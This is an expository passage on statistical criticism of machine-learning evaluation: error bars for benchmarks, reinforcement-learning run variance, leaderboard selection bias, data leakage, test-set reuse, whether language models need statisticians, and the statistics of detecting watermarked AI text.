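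Their own programme imitates physics. They look for formulas that predict the average behaviour of real networks and that an experiment could contradict, rather than guarantees for the worst case. One success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With the usual setup, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a very large model takes a lot of computation. Greg Yang and colleagues calculated how the settings must scale with width to keep the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same value for a large one. The calculation strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and researchers are still working out why it holds so well at the widths people use.

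## What statistical criticism has found in machine-learning evaluation

Suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 questions, and one gets 85% right and the other 87%. If the scores came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/1,000) ≈ 0.0155

or 1.55 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about −1 to +5 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

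But the models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Suppose their results, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, have a correlation of 0.7. Then both models are right on about 824 questions and both are wrong on about 104. Only the first is right on 26, and only the second on 46. As in Breiman's comparison on the hepatitis patients, the gap depends only on the cases that one of the two got right, here 72 questions. Its standard error is

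√(1.13² + 1.06² − 2 × 0.7 × 1.13 × 1.06) ≈ 0.85

where 1.13 and 1.06 are the standard errors of the two scores in points. The interval now runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the gap stands out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says the industry prints the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is real. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model called Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its rival Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming tasks and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test, but only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from chance.

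### Related questions and repeated answers

The usual formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Social scientists have long used "clustered" standard errors, which account for correlations between scores within each group. When Miller calculated them for an Anthropic model, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On the multilingual test, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, which was unusual, but Miller thinks those for reading tests were probably too narrow.

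A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance of answers to the same question)/n

for n questions. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Asking each question twice halves the second term and cuts the total variance by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the test still has the same questions.

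On true-or-false questions of this kind, making the model always give its most probable answer removes the randomness but does not reduce the total variance. Each question then gets the same score, 0 or 1, every time, so the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the total.

Even 1,000 questions may be too few. If the true gap between the two models in the opening example were 2 points, a test of that size would detect it at the usual 5% level only about 65% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target, would take about 1,420 questions. Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000, based on a calculation that gives 969 questions for a 3-point gap. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The correlation of 0.5 it assumes gives 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. But the calculation also assumes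 that the tester knows the model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. If the tester has only one right-or-wrong answer to each question, the number rises to about 3,600.

### Training the same program again

These error bars describe one finished model. Someone who claims that a training method is better must also account for the different results that come from training the same program again. These differences are especially large in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, such as points in a video game.

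Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied a benchmark that gives a program two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 Atari games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and usually report the median over the games. Most researchers had trained each algorithm only three or five times. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew small random sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

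The medians varied so much that a reliable estimate required 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm OTR was ahead of another, DER, in the published scores, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the newest algorithm, SPR, going from 5 runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a competitor.

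Some papers had also changed the scoring method. The usual score is the average at the end of training, but the paper on the CURL algorithm used a more generous method based on the highest scores. When the researchers scored DER that way, it did far better than CURL's published result. This case closely fits Efron's rule that new methods always look better than old ones.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance that, in a randomly chosen game, an algorithm beats the one it was said to improve on. For two identical algorithms, the chance would be 50%. For many of the published improvements it was between 50% and 70%, and for one it was between 40% and 50%.

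Running everything 100 times is too expensive for most laboratories, since even five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The researchers therefore proposed ways to get more from few runs:

1. Pool the scores from all runs and games, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. This average is less sensitive to one spectacular game than the mean, and varies less than the median.
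2. For each game, draw a new set of runs at random, with replacement, from the runs available, and recalculate the average.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The last two steps are a version of the bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1979. With only three runs, the intervals are still too narrow.

The paper won an award at NeurIPS and came with software for the calculations. That year the conference's checklist for authors included a question about whether papers reported error bars. Such checklists have since become more specific. The one in the appendix to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to state which source of variation the error bars capture and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. The problem persists, and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement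 Learning* (2026) returns to it.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Asking about error bars in a checklist does not ensure that many papers include them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although most of the papers appeared after NeurIPS added a question about error bars to its checklist. The review covered only benchmark papers, so the figure may not apply to papers that propose new methods. The figure is also approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well on how to classify it.

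Bean and colleagues also found a problem with how benchmarks choose their questions, which error bars cannot fix. Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random sample from all the questions someone might have asked, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions at random, and 12.3% used whatever data was easy to obtain. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score with a narrow interval would not show whether a model can handle larger numbers.

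Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and just over half of the papers gave evidence that their test measured that ability. Psychologists also check that scores on two tests of the same ability are correlated, and that scores on tests of different abilities are less correlated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

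### A leaderboard with private entries

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, compares models on visitors' own requests instead of a fixed set of questions. Each visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry method, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength and sets the odds of one beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. This corrects for some models facing weaker opponents. The site also publishes confidence intervals, and Miller credits it with making them popular.

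The usual confidence interval for a model's score is not valid if the score was chosen for being high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, and its 95% interval would miss the true value about half the time. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. New votes on the chosen version would show how much.

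Developers also received very different amounts of Arena data. Google and OpenAI models received about 19% and 20% of it, while 83 models with publicly released weights shared about 30%. The data are valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcement, though its official list of retired models had only 47 names.

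The auditors disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and that they began the study because the site seemed to show one of these models too rarely. In December 2024, after Cohere had asked about this, the organisers published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate, but the auditors reported that differences continued. They recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

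### Leakage

Contest organisers keep the test data away from competitors, but a scientist who uses machine learning to study a disease or a war usually holds all the data, so information from the test set can slip into training. This data leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives an extreme example with 50 cases, two classes and 5,000 measurements unrelated to the classes. The analyst picks the 100 measurements most correlated with the classes, and only then divides the cases to test a classifier. No classifier could have an error rate below 50% on new cases, but this one's appears to be 3% because the cases left out for testing had already helped to choose the measurements.

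Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found such errors. Together the reviews identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan divided the errors into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The test data are not separate. Some studies have no test set, or choose variables or fill in missing values using all the data, or have the same case in both sets.
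- The model uses information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from those the claim is about. A study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients tested its model on images from patients it had trained on.

Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at civil war prediction, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that methods such as random forests far outperformed logistic regression. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two reused a dataset prepared that way, and one used variables that stood in for the outcome. After correcting these errors, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex methods were not substantively better. This fits Rudin's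 expectation that simple models do about as well on noisy problems.

By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The proportion of affected papers varied widely. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions and other legal questions, but in 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging. The list cannot give an overall rate because it includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found them. Its growth also reflects more checking and does not mean that practice became worse. Many reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they would miss errors.

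Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a 21-question form for researchers to fill in, and a broader checklist called REFORMS followed. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had gathered more than 600 citations before anyone found its leakage. Neither the form nor the checklist comes with evidence that it has reduced errors.

### The ImageNet test set that lasted

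By 2019 researchers had been adjusting their models to the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade, despite Duda and Hart's old warning against "training on the testing data". To check the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. They then tested models from throughout the decade on the new images.

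All the models were less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from first place to third, and AlexNet, whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning, stayed in 64th.

| Model | Old ImageNet test | New ImageNet test | Change in rank |
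|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1st to 3rd |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | stayed 21st |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | stayed 64th |

Later models had a larger lead over earlier ones on the new images than on the old. Their lead would have shrunk if they had only adapted to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, but they could not rule out that reusing the old tests had inflated all the scores by about the same amount.

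Part of the drop came from a statistical error in building the new test. To match the difficulty of the old images, Recht and colleagues asked at least ten online workers about each candidate image, recorded the share who agreed that it showed the right object, and picked new images whose shares matched those of the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, the coins you keep will match the first pile on the recorded flips even though they are still fair.

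Some new images likewise had high shares of workers agreeing with their labels through luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, an average of 85.2% agreed with the label for old images and 80.7% for new ones. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

### Why reuse did less harm than theory allowed

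Suppose 100 programs answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The luckiest will score about 54%. Someone who sees all the scores can do better by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote will score about 60% on this test but only 50% on new questions.

Choosing the best of k models built without using test results can inflate a score only by an amount of order √(ln k/n), where n is the number of test cases, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 rules. Combining models according to their test scores can inflate it by an amount of order √(k/n). With 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the first amount is about 1 point and the second is about 14 points, which is why reusing a test set looked so dangerous.

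Researchers don't usually build models by the second method. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason: models make similar mistakes. Across pairs of 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both were wrong about an image 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. Similar models tend to score too high or too low together on a given test set, so testing 66 of them gives far fewer than 66 independent chances of a misleading score. The same overlap makes the paired standard error in the opening example small.

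The overlap also increased the number of models that a test set could safely evaluate. If nobody chose models in response to earlier scores, the standard calculation allowed about 257,000 models before there was a 5% risk that at least one score on 50,000 images was wrong by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the overlap roughly quadrupled that number.

Mania and colleagues think other factors probably contribute besides the one they propose. Researchers tend to react only when a model beats the previous record, so most test results have little influence on what they try next. A test with many possible answers, such as ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, is also harder to exploit than one with two.

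Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, provides a cleaner check for overfitting than the rebuilt ImageNet. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, and the organisers use another part, drawn from the same source, for the final ranking. A study of about a hundred contests found little sign of overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a paper by machine-learning researchers, says they had been "deeply surprised" by this line of work.

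The warning was still right in some cases. Researchers often choose a model's settings, such as the size of each training step, by trying many and keeping those that do best on held-out data. This can select settings that do worse on new data than others already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found this effect in about 40% of the searches it analysed. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examines whether model rankings remain valid when researchers tune every competing model directly on the test set, a case that earlier studies had not isolated. Researchers may consider this practice fair because all the models get the same advantage.

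### When the equations are already known

Statisticians have also tested neural networks against their own methods. Wu, Yang and Kou (2025), in *Are Statistical Methods Obsolete in the Era of Deep Learning?*, chose problems where scientists already have reliable equations and need to estimate the parameters in them from few, noisy measurements. One was a standard epidemic model, which divides people into susceptible, exposed but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered. Its parameters are the rates of contact between people, of becoming infectious and of recovering.

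The neural network represents the course of the epidemic as a curve. Training adjusts the curve and the unknown rates together to reduce both the curve's distance from the data and its departure from the equations. The user must choose how much weight each error gets. The statistical method, MAGI, is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over smooth curves, then updates it on both the data and the requirement that the curve obey the equations.

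Wu, Yang and Kou simulated 100 epidemics, each with 41 noisy measurements from the early phase. When the data covered all the groups, MAGI and the network reconstructed the observed period about equally well, though the network occasionally made large errors and its forecasts were clearly worse. In a more realistic version, the data left out the number of people exposed. MAGI estimated that number, the contact rate and the timing of the peak much more accurately than the network did, though it tended to overestimate the number exposed. The network did worse still on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system.

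The comparison favoured the network in one respect. The researchers tried 40 configurations, trained each five times and reported the most accurate ones, but someone with real data could not tell which those were. It favoured MAGI in others. Yang and Kou had helped to develop the method, the simulated data came from exactly the equations that both methods received, and the researchers had to set some of MAGI's parameters by hand when one group was missing. The results are good evidence that a statistical model can beat a flexible network when data are scarce and the equations are right. We can infer little from them about photographs or text, for which nobody has such equations.

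### Who made these criticisms

Wu was in Stanford's statistics department, Kou in Harvard's, and Yang in an industrial engineering school. Most of the other critics worked outside statistics departments. Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists. Agarwal's team worked at Google and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Singh and colleagues came mainly from Cohere and from universities. The 29 experts who reviewed benchmarks for Bean and colleagues specialised in language processing and machine learning. But Jacob Steinhardt, who helped find the bias in the new ImageNet test, holds a post in Berkeley's statistics department.

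The tools came largely from statistics and the social sciences, including the bootstrap, the Bradley–Terry model and clustered standard errors. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, by the statistician Su (2025), counts evaluation among the areas where language models need statistical methods. These studies support that view, but they also show that people outside statistics can apply the methods well. Miller's paper is for researchers "with some training in statistics", and its formulas are standard. The bias in the rebuilt ImageNet was much harder to spot. Recht's team knew the theory of test sets well and took great care over the matching, but a second team had to take new measurements to find the bias.

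## Whether language models need statisticians

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, statisticians have argued over whether machine learning will push their field aside. The case for alarm has four parts:

1. The modelling with the largest consequences now happens in machine learning.
2. A field that dismisses this work as mere engineering loses students, money and influence over standards.
3. The work needs what statisticians know.
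4. Nobody else will supply it.

A declining profession matters mainly to its members. It becomes everyone's problem only if AI developers need statistical knowledge and cannot get it elsewhere.

### Prediction and rule-making

Few statisticians dispute that machine learning leads in prediction, and Efron conceded it in 2020. Even the habit of judging a model on held-out cases owes little to statisticians. Recht (2025) writes in *Metascience of pull requests* that it was "invented by practice, not by a careful application of statistics", which fits the history of Highleyman's punch cards.

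But people also use models to make rules, and statistics still dominates that work. In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025), Recht calls the field "the mathematics of bureaucracy" and thinks it undervalues itself by not embracing that role. A drug regulator needs a procedure that companies, doctors and courts can all accept before anyone knows the result, and a trial with a prearranged analysis provides one. On this view, statistics could have little part in building AI and still keep much of its influence. Regulators who want evidence about AI systems may need the same kind of agreed procedure.

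### Students, money and standards

The evidence that statistics is losing students and money is mostly testimony. Several leading statisticians discussed the matter at a town hall during the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, the profession's large annual conference in North America, and Donoho and colleagues published the record in January 2026. Two of them described the problem but gave no figures. Bhramar Mukherjee, a biostatistician at Yale, said computer science attracts many students with a talent for numbers. Abel Rodriguez of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said statisticians who do applied work often struggle for funding because their projects don't fit any one discipline.

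Degree counts would only partly settle the question. Many departments have renamed themselves "statistics and data science", so a rise in their graduates could reflect demand for either subject. (Donoho told the meeting that simply joining the two is not going to work.) Graduates can also find good jobs even if their field has little influence on how companies test their models.

Statisticians' loss of influence over standards is easier to see. Most of the critics who have corrected machine-learning evaluation in recent years used statistical tools but worked outside statistics departments. It is less clear that snobbery about engineering caused this. Training a leading language model takes more computing power than any statistics department can afford, so statisticians would probably have been outsiders anyway. Mukherjee advised statisticians to accept that they are "unlikely to build better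 large language models themselves", and to collaborate instead of merely criticising.

### Xing's charge

Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Carnegie Mellon, told the town hall that the problem was statisticians' preference for abstraction. Statisticians make assumptions so that they can prove theorems, he said, but few of those assumptions hold in practice. Developers of language models depart from most of the usual practices in statistics. They assume little about the distribution of the data, use almost none of what linguists know about grammar, do arithmetic at low precision and discard data points that cause numerical errors. Their models still do well on law and medical exams.

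Xing also questioned what counts as knowledge, suggesting that a winemaker who reliably makes good wine by an inherited method may know as much as a chemist. He asked whether someone who has safely poured a glass of water 100 times needs to present the equations of fluid dynamics. Donoho, speaking last, called practically every point Xing made "solid gold" and said statisticians were in denial about them. Years earlier, the statistician Wasserman (2015) had made part of the same charge in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*. He wrote that the gap between convenient and realistic assumptions had become dangerously wide, and that a theorem can give people who use a method a false sense of security.

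Xing's opponents can use the glass of water example too. If the true chance of a spill were 3%, a run of 100 safe pours would still happen about 5% of the time. The record therefore rules out spill rates much above 3%, but not 2% or 1%. That is good enough for a dinner guest, but a machine that pours a million glasses a day could have the same record and spill 20,000 of them daily. This calculation needs no fluid dynamics, only the assumption that future pours will resemble past ones. Xing had listed "uncertainty quantification" among the terms that can create an illusion of understanding, yet here it shows how far a good record can be trusted. Rodriguez thought that managing uncertainty set statisticians apart, and admitted that they sometimes struggle to explain to others why it matters.

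### Su's case for statistics

Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the fullest argument that language models need statistics. He means statistics in the narrow sense, with interpretable parameters and statements of uncertainty, because in the broad sense a neural network is already statistics. He argues that language models are statistical because their abilities come largely from their training data and they choose each word partly at random. He also expects them to remain black boxes, because they have up to trillions of parameters, several quite different designs work about equally well, and developers change the designs faster than theorists can explain them. Su compares language models to the systems biologists study, whose behaviour usually can't be deduced from known laws, as it often can in physics, and so has to be studied with statistical inference.

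The forecast about black boxes may prove wrong. Simon and colleagues, for instance, expect a scientific theory of deep learning. Such a theory would still leave some need for statistics. Someone who knew exactly how a model worked would not know how often it fails its users, since that depends on what they ask. A guest on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* described a branch of statistics that reasons about the outputs of black boxes without modelling their insides. Conformal prediction is one such method.

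Three of Su's examples show how much statistics language models already contain.

The first step in teaching a model to follow people's preferences is to show them pairs of answers and ask which is better. Developers then give each answer a numerical reward r and assume, following the Bradley–Terry method, that

chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. Developers fit the rewards to people's recorded choices and then train the model to earn high rewards. Su cites studies in which this method represents the range of human preferences badly. This can happen when, for example, a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set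 of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the formula predicts an even split on every pair.

Another example is a regression that developers use to plan training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next word, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of words of training text. The other symbols are constants that developers estimate from smaller training runs. If β were 0.3, doubling the training text would cut the last term by about a fifth. Developers can use such a formula to choose the size of a model before they pay to train it.

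The third example makes models faster. A small model guesses the next few words, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, which takes about as long as writing one word. If P is the probability that the large model gives a word and Q the probability that the small one gives it, the large model accepts the guess with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the words to which the small model gave too little probability. The output then has exactly the large model's probabilities. Suppose the small model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives each 0.5. The small model guesses "cat" 60% of the time and the large one accepts five sixths of those guesses, so "cat" appears 50% of the time. The rejected guesses, 10% of the total, all become "dog", which raises "dog" from 40% to 50%.

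Statisticians have long used this accept-or-reject technique, which they call rejection sampling, but engineers at Google adapted it to language models. Google's DeepMind fitted the training formula. So although these examples are good evidence that language models need statistics, they are poor evidence that statisticians have to do the work.

### Whether theory should retreat

In August 2025 Tony Cai, then president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, asked in his presidential address whether statistics would lead in the new era or "be left behind". He saw that people increasingly judge research by benchmarks and predictive accuracy, but argued that statisticians should still use theory to explain why overparameterised models generalise, measure uncertainty in deep learning and find the limits of what anyone can learn from limited data.

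Cai's advice is closer to Xing's than their rhetoric suggests. Xing told people who love theory to explain large, consequential things, such as how much data and computing a real AI system needs, and Cai wants theory that is "deeply connected to applications". They still disagree about credibility, because Xing would accept a long record of reliable results without a proof.

Cai's historical argument is weaker. He says that several popular machine-learning algorithms, including logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, come from classical statistics. But decision trees came partly from artificial intelligence, and support vector machines came from Vapnik's group at Bell Labs. More importantly, none of these algorithms is the method behind ChatGPT.

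### What population does a language model describe?

Statisticians usually draw conclusions about a population from a sample. At the town hall, Xihong Lin, whose first reaction to ChatGPT was that it must be overfitting, asked what the target of inference should be for a language model, since nobody wants an estimate and confidence interval for each of a trillion uninterpretable parameters. Lin also asked how anyone could define a population when the training text comes from countless sources across the internet, and whether text that a model wrote should count as data.

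Some scholars doubt that even ordinary data come from a true distribution. Philip Dawid, a British statistician, says in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that "there never was a data generating process in the first place". In his view, there are only data, and models that people find useful. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that talk of a true distribution hides choices that researchers have made. In the diabetes records, for example, the return rate was higher when researchers counted every stay than when they counted each patient once. Neither rate is the true probability of return, and a hospital has to decide which one it needs. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* proposes that researchers work directly with the populations that matter.

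That proposal answers part of Lin's question. The hospital that uses a language model to label its discharge letters can take its own letters as the population, so it doesn't need to know what population the internet represents. The proposal is less helpful to someone asking what a model has learned from its training about people in general.

The source of the training data still affects who gets good results, as Lin's field shows. Geneticists predict disease risk from scores that add up the effects of many genetic variants. Over 20 years, about 86% of the studies behind such scores used people of European ancestry. Lin said the scores are about 50% as accurate for Asian populations as for European ones, and about 25% as accurate for African populations. More data of the same kind would make the scores more precise for Europeans but do little to close the gap. Lin's summary was that with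 big data, bias matters much more than variance.

### A theorem about missing information

Many defences of statistics list things that AI cannot do. Sosa and Betancourt think this is a mistake, because progress may make any such list out of date. They look instead for a limit that applies to every method, however clever.

Suppose 60% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 30% of those say yes. The true share of yes answers could be as low as 18%, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, or as high as 58%, if they would all have said yes, and the survey returns would be the same.

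The theorem covers every situation of this kind. Take two possible states of the world that produce data with exactly the same probabilities at every sample size, but in which the quantity of interest has different values. Then no method can be consistent in both states. (A method is consistent if its estimate is almost certain to be as close as you like to the truth once there are enough data.)

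To prove this, call an estimate close to a value if it lies within 10 points of it. The two possible truths, 18% and 58%, are 40 points apart, so no estimate can be close to both. The probabilities of landing close to 18% and close to 58% therefore add up to at most 100%. These probabilities depend only on the method and the distribution of the data, so they are the same in both states. A method that was consistent in both states would need each probability to approach 100%, but then their sum would approach 200%, which is impossible.

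By the same argument, for samples of any size, the estimate will be close to the truth no more than half the time in at least one of the two states.

Only information from outside the returns can settle the question. The researchers could telephone some of the people who did not reply, or assume that they resemble those who did. They could also report a range from 18% to 58%. The theorem therefore implies that people will need study designs and assumptions however powerful computers become.

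The theorem does not guarantee work for statisticians, because it limits human analysts exactly as much as machines. Sosa and Betancourt say that people without the title of statistician can do the necessary work. They also allow that future AI systems may contribute to every part of it, though they want people and institutions to stay responsible for the conclusions. An AI agent that could telephone the 40% who did not respond could collect the missing information itself.

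The theorem also has little to do with building a language model, because the training text always contains the next word, so the target is always observed. The danger comes when people use a model to analyse data. An AI system asked who should receive a treatment may name the patients at highest risk, although others might benefit more. Automation also makes it easy to try many analyses, and doing so carries the same risk of chance findings as letting twenty teams analyse one drug trial.

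### Detecting watermarked text

Watermarking is one of statisticians' most complete contributions to language models. It hides a signal in a model's text that someone with a secret key can recognise. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random. A watermark replaces the random draw with numbers that only look random. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed the scheme below, and OpenAI has implemented it internally.

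1. A program combines the secret key with the last few words to produce a number U between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. Nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones.
2. The model picks the word with the largest value of log(U)/P, where P is the word's probability.
3. To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the numbers and looks up the one that belongs to each word that appears. Call it Y.
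4. The tester adds up the scores −log(1 − Y) and compares the total with a threshold.

The second step leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If U is random, −log(U) behaves like the wait for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Dividing it by P gives the wait for an event that happens P times a minute on average. The model picks the word whose event comes first, and each word's event comes first with probability P. A reader without the key therefore sees text that is as good as before.

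A human author doesn't know the key, so Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score −log(1 − Y) then has mean 1 and variance 1. Over 200 words, the total has mean 200 and standard deviation √200, or about 14.1. The bell-curve approximation gives a 1% threshold of 200 + 2.33 × 14.1, or about 233, and the exact value is 234. The tester does not need the prompt, the model or its probabilities, which are normally unavailable. Statisticians call Y a pivot because its distribution under the hypothesis being tested does not depend on these unknowns.

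In watermarked text the chosen words tend to have high numbers. If the model had two equally likely words to choose from at every step, Y is the larger of two random numbers and the average score is 1.5. The total over 200 words then averages 300, with a standard deviation of about 16, and almost always exceeds 234.

The signal weakens when the model has little choice of next word. If one word has probability 0.99 at every step and another has 0.01, the total averages only about 210, and the test misses most such texts. A text would need more than 2,000 words for the test to have an even chance of detecting it. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, recorded about 5,000 next-word choices by a version of ChatGPT. In about 30% of them, the most likely word had a probability above 0.99.

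Li and colleagues asked whether Aaronson's score was the best one. They considered steps where no word's probability exceeds some cap, and looked for the score whose rate of missed detections falls fastest, as texts get longer, in the least favourable case. With a cap of 0.9, the least favourable case is two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The density of Y at a value y is then y^(1/9) + y⁹, while for human text it is 1 everywhere. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the most powerful test uses the ratio of the two densities, so the best score is

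log( y^(1/9) + y⁹ )

This score never exceeds 0.69, whereas Aaronson's has no upper limit, so a few numbers very close to 1 can dominate his total. In experiments the new scores did as well as the existing ones and sometimes better. The theory also explained an earlier finding that Aaronson's score usually beats a rival that adds up log(Y). Aaronson's score wins when the cap is above about 0.82, and the top word was more probable than that in 57% of the recorded choices.

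At a 1% error rate, a university that tested 10,000 honest essays of 200 words would wrongly accuse about 100 students. Raising the threshold to about 257 would cut the false accusations to about one, and the test would still catch more than 99% of the texts written with two equally likely words at every step. The calculation assumes that the numbers for different words are independent, which fails if a text keeps repeating the same phrase. Paraphrasing or translating a text can also weaken the watermark, and the test works only if the company has installed one.

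Detectors that need no watermark have improved since 2024, when Li and colleagues described most of them as neither accurate nor reliable. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a Columbia statistics blog, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 AI passages written from simple prompts, but it missed 30 of 297 when the AI was told to imitate a particular author. Even so, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 0.6%, and that estimate applies only to writers like those in the test. A watermark's error rate follows from the secret key and holds for any writer who doesn't know it. But Pangram can check text from companies that use no watermark, which will matter more to many teachers.

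### Who will do the work

The weakest part of the case for alarm is the claim that only statisticians will supply statistical knowledge. Aaronson proposed a valid test for his watermark before statisticians analysed it. Engineers adapted rejection sampling for language models, and computer scientists found most of the flaws in benchmarks.

Su doesn't make that claim. He warns that computer scientists, many of whom now learn a good deal of statistics as students, may "develop these solutions on their own", and that their versions may lack rigour. He adds that if statisticians wait for the field to settle, their better methods may arrive too late to replace worse ones already in use.

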